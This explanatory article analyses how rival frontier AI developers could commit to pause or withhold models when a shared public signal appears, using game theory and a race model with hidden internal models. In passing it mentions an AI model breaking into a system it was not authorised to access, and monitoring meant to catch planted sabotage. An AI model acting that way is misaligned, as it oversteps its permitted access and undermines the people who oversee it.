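# Conditional commitments to pause or release frontier AI on a shared public signal

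## What a conditional commitment on a shared signal is

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They say the technology has benefits but also serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, or AI systems that people can no longer control. Each company might prefer that the whole field slow down, but might also fear being the only one to do so. A company that stops alone loses customers and its technical lead to competitors that continue, and one of them builds the dangerous model anyway.

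Within nine hours in September 2026, the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Any of them could in theory have slowed down that same afternoon, but their proposals "depend upon mutual collaboration", as Huamani and Chan (2026) observed a few days later in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from later that year, describes the difficulty from inside one company, which was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

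A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a stated way if a stated condition comes true. Here the condition is a public signal, one that every party sees and knows the others see. When the signal appears, every developer that signed the promise pauses (stops certain named activities for a time) or holds back a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for a milder approach he calls pacing, which slows capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", without a full stop.

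### The six parts

A workable promise of this kind needs six parts. The *trigger* is the observable event or measurement that brings the promise into force. The *certifier* is the person or body that declares whether the trigger has occurred. Without a certifier, each company judges for itself, and a company about to take the lead has a strong incentive to judge leniently. The *promised action* is what the developers will stop or hold back, and how soon. The *compliance check* provides evidence that they did it. The *exit condition* is what a developer must show before it may resume paused work or release a held model. The *penalty* is what a developer loses by breaking its promise.

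The following clause contains all six. It is an invention, numbers included.

> If the Testing Board announces that any signatory's model has completed at least half of the Board's month-long AI research tasks without human help, every signatory will, within 72 hours, stop all training runs above the agreed size and release no new model. While the pause lasts, each signatory will give the Board's inspectors weekly access to its data-centre job logs and power records. A signatory may resume once the Board confirms that its monitoring caught at least 95 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. A signatory that trains or releases in breach of this clause forfeits the $2 billion it paid into escrow on signing.

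The Board is the certifier, and the research tasks supply the trigger. The word "any" means that one company's model starts the pause for all of them. A lot can still go wrong. For example, the Board can only test models it has access to, and a developer may have had a model for months before anyone outside learns of it (the deployment lag).

### Own model, rivals' conduct, common signal

Most conditional promises about AI made before 2026 depended on the developer's own model rather than on a shared signal. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, set out the standard account in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. He called such promises if-then commitments and described their form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment, development, or both.

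Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the model has what he calls a tripwire capability. The developer may then deploy the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

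Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers approximate it. They might have volunteers do laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. More often they give the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task, because a model that fails them is probably some way from being able to do the task itself. The promise can leave a margin by taking effect when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

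Three developers had published frameworks along these lines by the time Karnofsky wrote, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to develop further only those that scored "high" or lower. Part of the appeal of this format is that people can sign up without agreeing on when the danger will come. People who expect it soon get safeguards soon, while anyone who thinks it will never come has promised little beyond running some tests.

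Rivals that have promised nothing are a problem for voluntary commitments. Karnofsky did not expect such commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he thought regulation, and probably international coordination, would have to follow. In the meantime, he described an "escape clause" that lets a developer drop its commitments if somebody who does not follow them comes close to building a more capable model. This seems a reasonable precaution for any single company, but it makes the company's commitment depend partly on its rivals' progress.

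(Some conditions are more private still. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, among other things. Rivals cannot observe a belief, and could not time a pause of their own by it.)

A company can also make its commitment openly conditional on its rivals, as in "we stop if they stop". AI Lab Watch, a website that keeps a scorecard of AI developers and a list of their commitments, recommends this for steps that would be good if everyone took them but costly and ineffective for one company alone. It says the company should promise to act if it gets assurance that all the other frontier developers will too, and should explain how it could get that assurance. The explanation is the hard part. If two companies each promise to stop if the other stops,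 they both keep their word even if they both carry on forever. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary, criticizes an Anthropic pledge of June 2026 on these grounds. By its account, the pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and it calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is a little harsh, since such a pledge at least lets rivals know that an offer is open, but it does leave every company waiting for another to move first.

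With a common signal, no signatory has to stop first. They all carry on until the event, then stop on the same date and for the same reason. A company's engineers need to know whether the Board has made its announcement, not whether a competitor has already shut down its training run. The signal is common because everyone can see it and it obliges everyone, so the event can concern a single company's model, as it does in the invented clause. The signatories still have to trust one another to act once the signal appears, which is why the clause keeps the compliance check and the penalty. A signal that changes what each company expects of the rest can also help with that trust. Somebody still has to sign first, but this puts that company at little disadvantage if the agreement takes effect only when every named developer has signed.

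A common signal, which stops every developer at once, is easy to confuse with a common yardstick, which each developer applies to its own models. OpenAI proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing beyond successive capability thresholds. It favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It does not specify whether one developer reaching a threshold would oblige the others to do anything, which affects whether the leading company keeps its lead. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale, and the leader has reached it while its nearest rival is at 90. Under a common yardstick, the leader waits at 100 until its safeguards are good enough, while the rival keeps training until it also reaches 100, and the lead disappears. Under a common signal, both stop when the leader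 reaches 100, so the rival stays at 90. The leader would presumably prefer the signal, but the rival may well object to stopping because of a model it did not build.

### Evidence of danger and evidence of compliance

The trigger and the compliance check need different evidence. The trigger depends on evidence that a model is dangerous, such as a test score or an incident in which the model broke into a system it wasn't authorised to access. To check compliance, a certifier needs evidence of whether a company has stopped what it promised to stop. A certifier could be right about the danger and still not know whether the company has complied. Compliance is arguably harder to show, because it requires showing that something is not happening in any data centre the company owns or rents.

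The accord that several AI companies signed with the White House in 2026 includes arrangements for gathering evidence of both danger and compliance. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of December. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by the end of January 2027 to review its compliance with the accord. The committee might not reassure competitors much, because it belongs to the board of the company under review.

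Outsiders may have little evidence for checking whether a company has paused. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. It still believes that something moved, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is decent evidence that a delay took place, but a rival could not use it to tell whether pretraining was under way in any given week.

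### Training, internal use and release

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". To hold a model back, a developer can stop training, which is the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable. It can also stop internal use, in which its own staff and automated agents use the model, often to develop the next one. Or it can withhold release, so that customers and the public get no access.

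A halt to training leaves every finished model on sale. Withholding a model's release makes the public safer from misuse, but thieves can still steal it and the developer can still use it. Outsiders also learn less about what the newest systems can do because they can't try them. A ban on internal use would most directly affect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, but outsiders can't easily see what a company does internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under Amodei's proposals, developers would assess risks whenever they began to train, internally use or release a new frontier model, and regulators could block any of these steps.

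The invented clause stops training and release but not internal use. A signatory could halt its runs on time, open its logs, and comply fully while using its best model to design a successor throughout the pause. It would then restart from further ahead. Adding "internal use" to the list of stopped activities would prevent this, but it would also keep safety researchers from using the model. The drafters would have to exempt safety work, and somebody would have to decide what qualifies. If the company decides, the exemption could grow quite large.

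### A pause with no trigger: the 2023 letter

The best-known call for an AI pause had hardly any of these elements. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter collected 31,810 signatures.

The letter includes a promised action but no trigger, because the pause was to start at once, and no certifier, because there was nothing to certify. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", but, as Fortune (2023) noted, it did not explain how verification would work. For an exit, it set a minimum length and expressed the hope that labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Outside experts were to audit those protocols, but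 the letter gave nobody the job of auditing the pause itself. The nearest thing to a penalty was an appeal to governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

Even the promised action was vague, since "more powerful than GPT-4" does not specify how to measure power. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, and said that systems already on the market could stay there. The institute also believed, reasonably, that the labs would themselves like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It did not propose a way for them all to commit together.

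No pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted their work because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. The labs might have ignored a conditional request just as thoroughly. But a conditional promise is easier to agree to, because a company gives up nothing on the day it signs, and a sceptic can sign in the belief that the trigger will never be met. This is also a reason to worry that such promises show little commitment. An unconditional pause is easier to explain, has fewer parts for a company to game, and avoids the risk of a missed alarm, in which a danger arrives without setting off the trigger.

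In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This statement includes a rough exit condition, but it still has no trigger and names nobody to declare that the consensus has been reached.

### Holding back and releasing

A rule for holding back is also a rule for releasing if it has an exit condition. "No release above the threshold until the monitoring passes its test" and "release above the threshold once the monitoring passes its test" permit and forbid the same things. OpenAI's proposal has this form, since a developer that reaches the threshold must wait until it shows sufficient safeguards and may then go past it.

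A developer that holds back a finished model loses revenue every week, so it will want to know in advance what would allow it to sell the model and whether its competitors must pass the same test. If the developers agree only on when to stop, the original fear will return as the pause ends, because each will wonder who will restart first.

The rule also grants permission before the trigger fires. Under the invented clause, every signatory may train and release whatever it likes until the Testing Board makes an announcement. A company could present the lack of an announcement as evidence that models are safe, even though it shows only that the Board has not yet seen a model finish half the tasks.

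## Why a public signal can help rivals stop together

Whether a public alarm would lead rival developers to stop depends largely on what each expects the other to do. The example below uses game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, with invented payoffs. Two developers each choose to pause or continue without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs measure how well a developer does overall, counting its profits, its position in the race and the damage it would suffer in a disaster.

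| | Both pause | Both continue | Pausing alone | Continuing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 4 each | 1 each | 0 | 3 |
| There is no danger | 3 each | 5 each | 1 | 6 |

If there is no danger, a developer does better by continuing, regardless of what its rival does (6 rather than 3, or 5 rather than 1). If the danger is real, it does better by doing the same as its rival. Pausing yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, and continuing yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival continues.

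### How accurate a public alarm must be

Suppose both developers can see a public alarm, and developer A expects developer B to pause whenever it sounds. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, given that the alarm has sounded. A's average payoffs are then:

- from pausing, 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q
- from continuing, 3q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 3q

Pausing is at least as good for A as continuing when 3 + q ≥ 6 − 3q, so q must be at least 75%. A should therefore obey the alarm only if at least 75% of alarms are right.

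An alarm can catch nearly every danger and still miss this mark, because false alarms add up when danger is uncommon. Suppose the chance of danger is 20% before any alarm sounds, and the alarm detects 90% of real dangers. In 1,000 such situations, 200 are dangerous and the alarm sounds in 180 of them. For 75% of all alarms to be real, at most 60 can be false. The other 800 situations are safe, so the alarm can sound in at most 7.5% of them.

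With a false-alarm rate of 6%, about 79% of alarms are right. A gets 3.79 on average from pausing and 3.63 from continuing, so it pauses, and B reasons in the same way. When the alarm is silent, both continue. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its own behaviour while the other's stays the same. It gives each of them 4.64 on average, compared with 4.2 if they always continued. (Always pausing would give them only 3.2, since four times out of five there is nothing to pause for.)

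### Two private readings

Now suppose there is no public alarm, and each developer runs a private test instead. Each test detects 90% of real dangers, and the tests' errors are independent. Each developer plans to pause if its own test comes back positive. A learns as much about the danger from its test as it did from the public alarm, but it no longer knows for certain what B has seen.

Of 1,000 situations, 200 are dangerous, and A's test raises an alarm in 180 of them. B's test also raises an alarm in 162 of those 180, and A gains 1 point each time by pausing with B. In the other 18, A loses 1 point each time by pausing alone, so its net gain is 144 points. If the false-alarm rate is f, A's test also raises an alarm in 800f of the 800 safe situations. When A pauses in these, it loses 3 points if B pauses too and 4 if B continues, for a total loss of 800f × (4 − f) points. This loss stays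 below the 144-point gain only if f is below about 4.6%.

At a rate of 6%, the loss is 189 points, so A ignores its own test. B does the same, and neither ever pauses. The public alarm worked at this rate, even though two independent tests contain more information than one.

The developers could recover that information by pooling their tests into one public alarm. In 1,000 situations, an alarm that sounded only when both tests did would give 162 true alarms and about 3 false ones. One that sounded when either test did would give 198 true alarms but about 93 false ones. Only 68% of its alarms would be right, and neither developer would obey it. A panel of outside evaluators would also have to choose how many of its members must agree before the alarm sounds.

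### An alarm that both ignore

So far we have assumed that A expects B to obey the alarm. If A instead expects B to ignore it and continue, pausing gives A 0 when the danger is real and 1 when it isn't, while continuing gives it 1 and 5 in the same cases. So A continues, and B does too if it expects the same of A. Both continuing is therefore also an equilibrium, however accurate the alarm is. Both developers can believe a perfect alarm, know that the other believes it, and still continue.

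Each rival therefore needs some confidence that the other will pause. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, A should pause only if it is at least 91% sure that B will. With a perfect alarm, 50% would be enough.

A commitment can supply this confidence, and it can also make a less accurate alarm worth following. Suppose each developer binds itself to follow the alarm on condition that the other does the same. Neither can then continue while the other pauses, so each only has to compare pausing together, which gives 3 + q, with continuing together, which gives q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Pausing together is at least as good once q reaches 40%. In the 1,000 situations, they could tolerate 270 false alarms alongside the 180 true ones, a false-alarm rate of about 34%.

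At rates between 7.5% and 34%, both developers are better off if both obey the signal, but each would rather keep going when it tells them to stop. In that range, a public signal achieves nothing unless something holds them to their promise to obey it. Below 7.5%, the promise is needed mainly to assure each developer that the other will obey.

These percentages depend on the payoffs, and nobody knows the real payoffs. A developer deciding whether to pause would have to assign numerical values to the likely outcomes of AI systems building their own successors. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that there are no clear frameworks for thinking about those outcomes.

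### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the idea that an outside signal can coordinate players who have signed no agreement. In what game theorists now call a correlated equilibrium, a device gives each player information before they act, and each has a rule for responding to it. No player can gain by abandoning its rule while the others keep theirs. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a review written fifty years later, describe an equivalent version in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and everyone prefers to obey. The 75% requirement is an obedience condition of this kind.

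One of Aumann's examples shows how a signal can help both players. In simplified form, two players each choose to be soft or hard. They get 6 each if both are soft and nothing if both are hard. If only one is hard, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. A device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both soft, only the first player hard, or only the second player hard. Each player learns only its own part. A player told to be hard knows that the other is soft, so it obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. A player told to be soft is equally likely to face a soft or a hard opponent, so it also obeys, because obeying averages 4 and switching averages 3.5. Overall, each player averages 5. Aumann's full game has a third action, which rules out equilibria where one player is always hard, and the best equilibrium without the device gives each player only 4⅔.

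Secrecy helps in that game, because a player that knew its opponent had been told to play soft would play hard. Developers in danger want to stop together, so secrecy hurts them. An alarm also gives information about the payoffs, whereas Aumann's device is no more informative than a coin toss. Forges and Ray describe a later extension, the Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator knows the true situation. A certifier is closer to this kind of mediator, although a real certifier would know much less.

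The alarm works only if the developers also roughly agree about the danger. Aumann's original paper allowed players to hold different probabilities, and he assumed shared ones only in a second paper, in 1987. With a 6% false-alarm rate, a developer will obey the alarm only if it previously put the chance of danger at one in six or higher. One that put it at 5% would raise its estimate to 44% after hearing the alarm, and would continue. Because 44% is above the 40% needed to make a binding promise worthwhile, this developer would be willing to sign one, but would want to break it when the alarm sounded.

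Duffy and Feltovich tested experimentally whether people follow such signals. Forges and Ray report that subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that were in their interest to follow if others did too, and 53% of those that weren't. Both rates are well below 91%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment used a different game and its subjects were not making decisions about a company's future.

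A signal alone cannot help if continuing is always the better choice. In the example, the payoff for continuing alone when the danger is real is 3. If it were 5, each developer would want to continue even if it knew that the danger was real and that its rival would pause, so no alarm would be accurate enough. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. A binding promise would still work if at least 40% of alarms were right, because it removes the option of continuing alone.

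Real races may be more like the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where unsafe development beats safe development in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who are always safe end with 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe end with 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping the risk they have built up. If that risk is higher than about 13%, they would do better if both were always safe, but each is still tempted to be unsafe in every round.

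### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that having many of these layers of knowledge can still be very different from having common knowledge. In his game, two players must coordinate, but only one of them learns the situation. The other finds out by email, which sometimes fails to arrive.

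The argument works with the payoffs in the example. Suppose A learns for certain that the danger is real. A's computer automatically emails B's, B's computer sends a confirmation, A's confirms that confirmation, and so on until an email is lost. Each email has a 1% chance of being lost.

If B receives nothing, it concludes that there is almost certainly no danger, and it continues. Suppose A has sent its warning and heard nothing back. Either the warning or B's reply was lost. The warning is slightly more likely to have been lost, because B could reply only if the warning arrived. So A thinks B is more likely than not to be continuing. Since pausing when danger is certain is worthwhile only if B is at least 50% likely to pause, A continues. Suppose instead that B has received the warning and replied, but has heard nothing more. B's reply is slightly more likely to have been lost than A's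 next email, and if the reply was lost, A is continuing. So B continues too. The same reasoning applies however many emails get through.

Few executives would follow this argument for two hundred steps, and after a dozen confirmations they would probably just pause. The first steps are more realistic, because a company that privately warns a competitor can't be sure that the warning reached the right person or that the competitor believed it. *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds under more realistic timing, and for larger groups that meet publicly but never all together. A series of calls between pairs of developers might therefore fail where one joint meeting would succeed.

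A mediator can help if it informs both sides in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) finds that players can then coordinate without common knowledge, as long as messages fail rarely enough, with the threshold depending on the payoffs. In the example, if the mediator is certain of the danger and emails both developers separately, they could still coordinate with up to a 50% chance of each email failing, because a developer that received one would think its rival at least 50% likely to have received the other.

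It would be even better if the Testing Board in the invented clause published its finding, using words whose meaning the signatories had agreed on beforehand. If the announcement were ambiguous, every signatory could see it and still not know whether the others thought it counted as the signal.

### Shared errors and private knowledge

When a shared test misses a danger, both developers continue despite it. In the example, this happens in 10% of dangerous situations, whereas two independent tests would both miss the danger in only 1%. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) examines a related problem, in which people rely too heavily on information that everyone else can see.

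In their model, each person wants to choose an action close to both an unknown quantity and what others choose. Everyone sees one public signal and one private signal. If α is the precision of the public signal (the inverse of its variance), β the precision of the private one, and r the weight people place on matching each other, they give the public signal a weight of α / (α + β(1 − r)). If the two signals are equally precise and r is one half, people give the public signal two thirds of the weight, although the best estimate of the unknown quantity would give it half. The extra weight is rational because the public signal also helps people predict one another, but it magnifies the effect of any error in that signal. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds the same heightened sensitivity to public information in a broader class of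 games where people gain by acting alike.

Morris and Shin conclude that a more precise public signal can sometimes leave people worse off. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, countered that their model is "actually pro transparency". Their equations give him some support, since extra precision does harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as the private one. The model assumes that society gains nothing when people match each other's actions. For developers facing a real danger, most of the benefit comes from stopping together, so the case against public signals is weaker.

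Private knowledge is a greater problem for the alarm. Because of the deployment lag, a developer may have test results that nobody else has. Suppose the public alarm, which has a 6% false-alarm rate, sounds, but A's own independent and equally accurate test finds no danger. A's estimate of the danger falls from 79% to 29%, and A wants to continue even if B is sure to pause. B cannot see A's test result, so it cannot tell whether A will pause when the alarm sounds.

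According to Morris and Shin, research on global games finds that a situation with several equilibria under common knowledge may have only one when private information is accurate enough. That equilibrium need not be the one in which everyone pauses.

### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, voluntary promises that can depend on one another can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Repeated play can produce the same range of outcomes, but these conditional commitments do it in a single round. In the example, a developer can secure a payoff of 4.2 by always continuing. If both developers obey the 6% alarm, each gets 4.64, so some pair of conditional commitments supports this outcome.

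Conditional promises are hard to write without making them circular. If two players each promise "we stop if they stop", they keep their word whether both stop or neither does. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment respond to the other player's *commitment* rather than to the resulting action.

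In one example, a divorcing couple each hire a lawyer, who can be tough or flexible. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. Each lawyer knows the other's type. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, the two sides cooperate in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

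*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that one player's promise can solve the prisoner's dilemma only if it is conditional. A developer could, for example, promise to pause on the public signal if its rival has signed the same text, and to continue otherwise. The paper also notes that conditional promises are typically much harder for one party to construct, and that most of those in society may require several parties to consent before they take effect.

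The theorem assumes that each commitment can respond to exactly what the other player has committed to. Developers can easily publish a promise, but its text may not reveal what a company would actually do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that these schemes require players to reveal their commitment strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that code may be impossible to inspect fully, and that someone could modify it after the inspection. The intentions of a company's board are even harder to inspect. Kalai and colleagues leave open what players could achieve with only partly observable commitments.

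The main theorem also doesn't cover players with private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends it to them, but only for outcomes that give no player a reason to misreport what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* goes further by letting players reveal what they know under agreed conditions. However, it assumes that the players are computer agents that are transparent to one another, which developers are not.

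The theorem's other large assumption is that commitments, once chosen, are carried out automatically. In practice, a company's board can reconsider, and may well want to. If the false-alarm rate is 22.5%, half of all alarms are right, and pausing together gives each developer 3.5, compared with 3 if both continue. But a developer that breaks its promise while its rival keeps to it gets 4.5, so the penalty for breach would have to exceed 1 point to deter it. Legal contracts can impose such a penalty, but *Conditional Recall* notes that they leave some situations unspecified and are expensive to enforce.

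Even if binding promises were available, developers would have to settle on the same one. The theorem allows many equilibria, including one in which nobody commits. Kalai and colleagues think that people who can talk beforehand are fairly likely to agree on a contract, as buyers and sellers of houses do. But in an experiment that Forges and Ray review, Georgalos and colleagues offered pairs of people the chance to commit to a random device that would give both a higher average payoff than the game's only equilibrium, and fewer than 10% of pairs accepted. About 70% of the subjects accepted an equivalent lottery when choosing alone. In a very similar game that Forges and Ray work through, committing raises each player's average payoff from 3 to 4. They suggest that people may have disliked a device that would not let them "win" in two of its three outcomes.

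Kalai and colleagues say their result extends to more than two players if those who keep their promises can coordinate their response to one who doesn't. With several frontier developers, the simplest such response is for everyone to continue if anyone refuses to sign, but this gives every developer a veto over the pause. If the others agree to pause anyway, the developer that refused can continue alone and take the lead.

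## When rivals keep to a slower pace over time

The developers in the last section's example chose only once, without seeing each other's choice. Real developers choose again every week, and each can speed up if it finds that the other has raced ahead. Fear of provoking that response might hold both back, even with no contract or penalty. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when this fear would be enough.

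### Two firms and a safety threshold

In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it can stop growing but never fall. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g. Because g is above 0 but below 1, the capability of a firm that keeps racing will eventually pass the threshold.

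There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. A hazard of 0.20 a year means about an 18% chance of disaster within a year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

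Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r, which must exceed α − β for the value of racing forever to be finite. Pacing means both firms move at speed g, exactly on the threshold, and take no risk.

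The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let α = 0.6, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.7, with time in years, and assume the hazard does not depend on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. The discount rate is steep, since profits a year away count for about half as much as profits today.

### How dangerous racing must be

Each firm's profits grow at α − β, or 0.3 a year, if both race, and at g(α − β), or 0.15 a year, if both pace. Pacing together lowers each firm's growth by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.15 a year but avoids the hazard. If the hazard is below 0.15, racing is worth more to both firms, so they cannot sustain permanent pacing when they start level. Exchanging promises would not help, because neither firm would want the deal.

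A second boundary depends on how a leading firm responds to a rival that never slows down. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and moves at speed g = 0.5 instead of 1. It gives up one unit of capability every 1/(1 − g) = 2 years and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Each lost unit lowers its log profits by α = 0.6, while two years of safety spare it twice the annual hazard. Slowing down is worthwhile even against a racing rival if the annual hazard is above (1 − g)α = 0.30.

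These boundaries give three regions:

- Below 0.15, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From 0.15 to 0.30, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 0.30, pacing is an equilibrium, but a strategy of racing from every position is not.

If the hazard grows as the leader gets further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an "effective hazard" equal to 1/R − (r − α + β), where R is the value of racing forever from the threshold, measured in years of current profit. The boundaries keep the same form.

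In the middle region, restraint is worthwhile only if the rival responds to it. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, between the boundaries of 0.5 and 1, and one firm starts on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader races immediately, its future profits are worth 0.3448. If it slows until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, they are worth 0.3396, so the leader races. But if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 by the paper's formulas, and the leader slows. To slow down, the leader therefore needs to believe that its rival will eventually stop racing.

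Even then, the leader loses its lead. In the paper's pacing strategy, the trailing firm races until it catches up, as it would under the common yardstick described earlier. The paper does not analyse a common signal that stops both firms at once.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.8 in the illustrative example, the boundaries would fall to 0.06 and 0.12, because a firm that kept pace with safety would give up less growth. Patience also helps if the hazard increases with distance from the threshold, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. The middle region, where the outcome depends on expectations, has width (1 − g)β, so it covers a wider range of hazards when each firm's progress hurts its rival more.

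Whether firms will pause also depends on where they start. Suppose the hazard is 0.20 and two evenly matched firms are already above the threshold. They will pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 months. At a hazard of 0.25, the limit is about 5.7 months. If the wait would be longer, they keep racing, because during a pause they give up growth while still being exposed to the danger. These figures depend heavily on the steep discount rate, but they suggest that a trigger should fire early. By the time models are far beyond what safety measures can handle, the firms may no longer find a pause worthwhile.

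### When rivals' newest models are hidden

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag of length L, so a model developed today becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only after L has passed. If one firm secretly starts racing, its rival keeps pacing until it finds out, L later, and then races too. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps.

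With a constant hazard λ, their formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 1.82 in the example. At a hazard of 0.20, cheating is worth 1.67 if the rival notices at once, 1.78 if it takes six months to notice, and 1.87 if it takes a year. So pacing survives a six-month lag but not a twelve-month one. The table gives the longest lag it survives at each hazard.

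| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can be sustained |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | None |
| 0.16 | 1.5 months |
| 0.18 | 4.7 months |
| 0.20 | 8.5 months |
| 0.25 | 22 months |
| 0.28 | 3.4 years |
| 0.30 or more | Any lag |

At 0.30 or above, a firm whose rival is pacing would not want to race even if the rival never found out.

A public trigger that responds only to released models has this kind of lag built in. If releases trail internal models by a year, and nothing else penalises cheating, pacing holds only at hazards above about 0.22. Cutting the lag to three months would lower that threshold to about 0.17. In this range, seeing rivals' internal models matters as much as any promise they make. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest using an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who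 works inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. Their example is METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models.

However, better visibility would not end a race that had already started. In the version with a lag, racing by both firms is an equilibrium at every hazard when they are level, even above 0.30. If one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the danger stays the same and the slower firm only loses profits. (Above 0.30, the model rules out only a strategy of racing in every position, including when a firm is ahead.) Two firms could both know that racing is extremely dangerous, see each other's models within days, and still race because each expects the other to. They would need a way to slow down together, which a public signal might provide.

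Below a hazard of 0.15, neither visibility nor a signal makes the firms want to pace. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so racing may still be bad for society at these hazards. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be willing to pace at lower hazards.

The model has only two firms. If a third kept racing, it would set the frontier by itself, and the other two could not reduce the danger by slowing down. Both firms in the model also know the hazard, whereas real developers disagree about its size. A firm that estimated it at 0.10 would want to race even if its rival estimated it at 0.25.

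The analysis treats safety progress as outside the firms' control as well. In reality, a pause might speed up safety research by freeing staff and computing power for it, or slow it down if researchers need the newest models to work on. The analysis also makes the generous assumption that hidden models do no harm until they are deployed. A developer that used a hidden model to build the next one could create danger and gain an advantage long before outsiders noticed.

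### When bad luck looks like cheating

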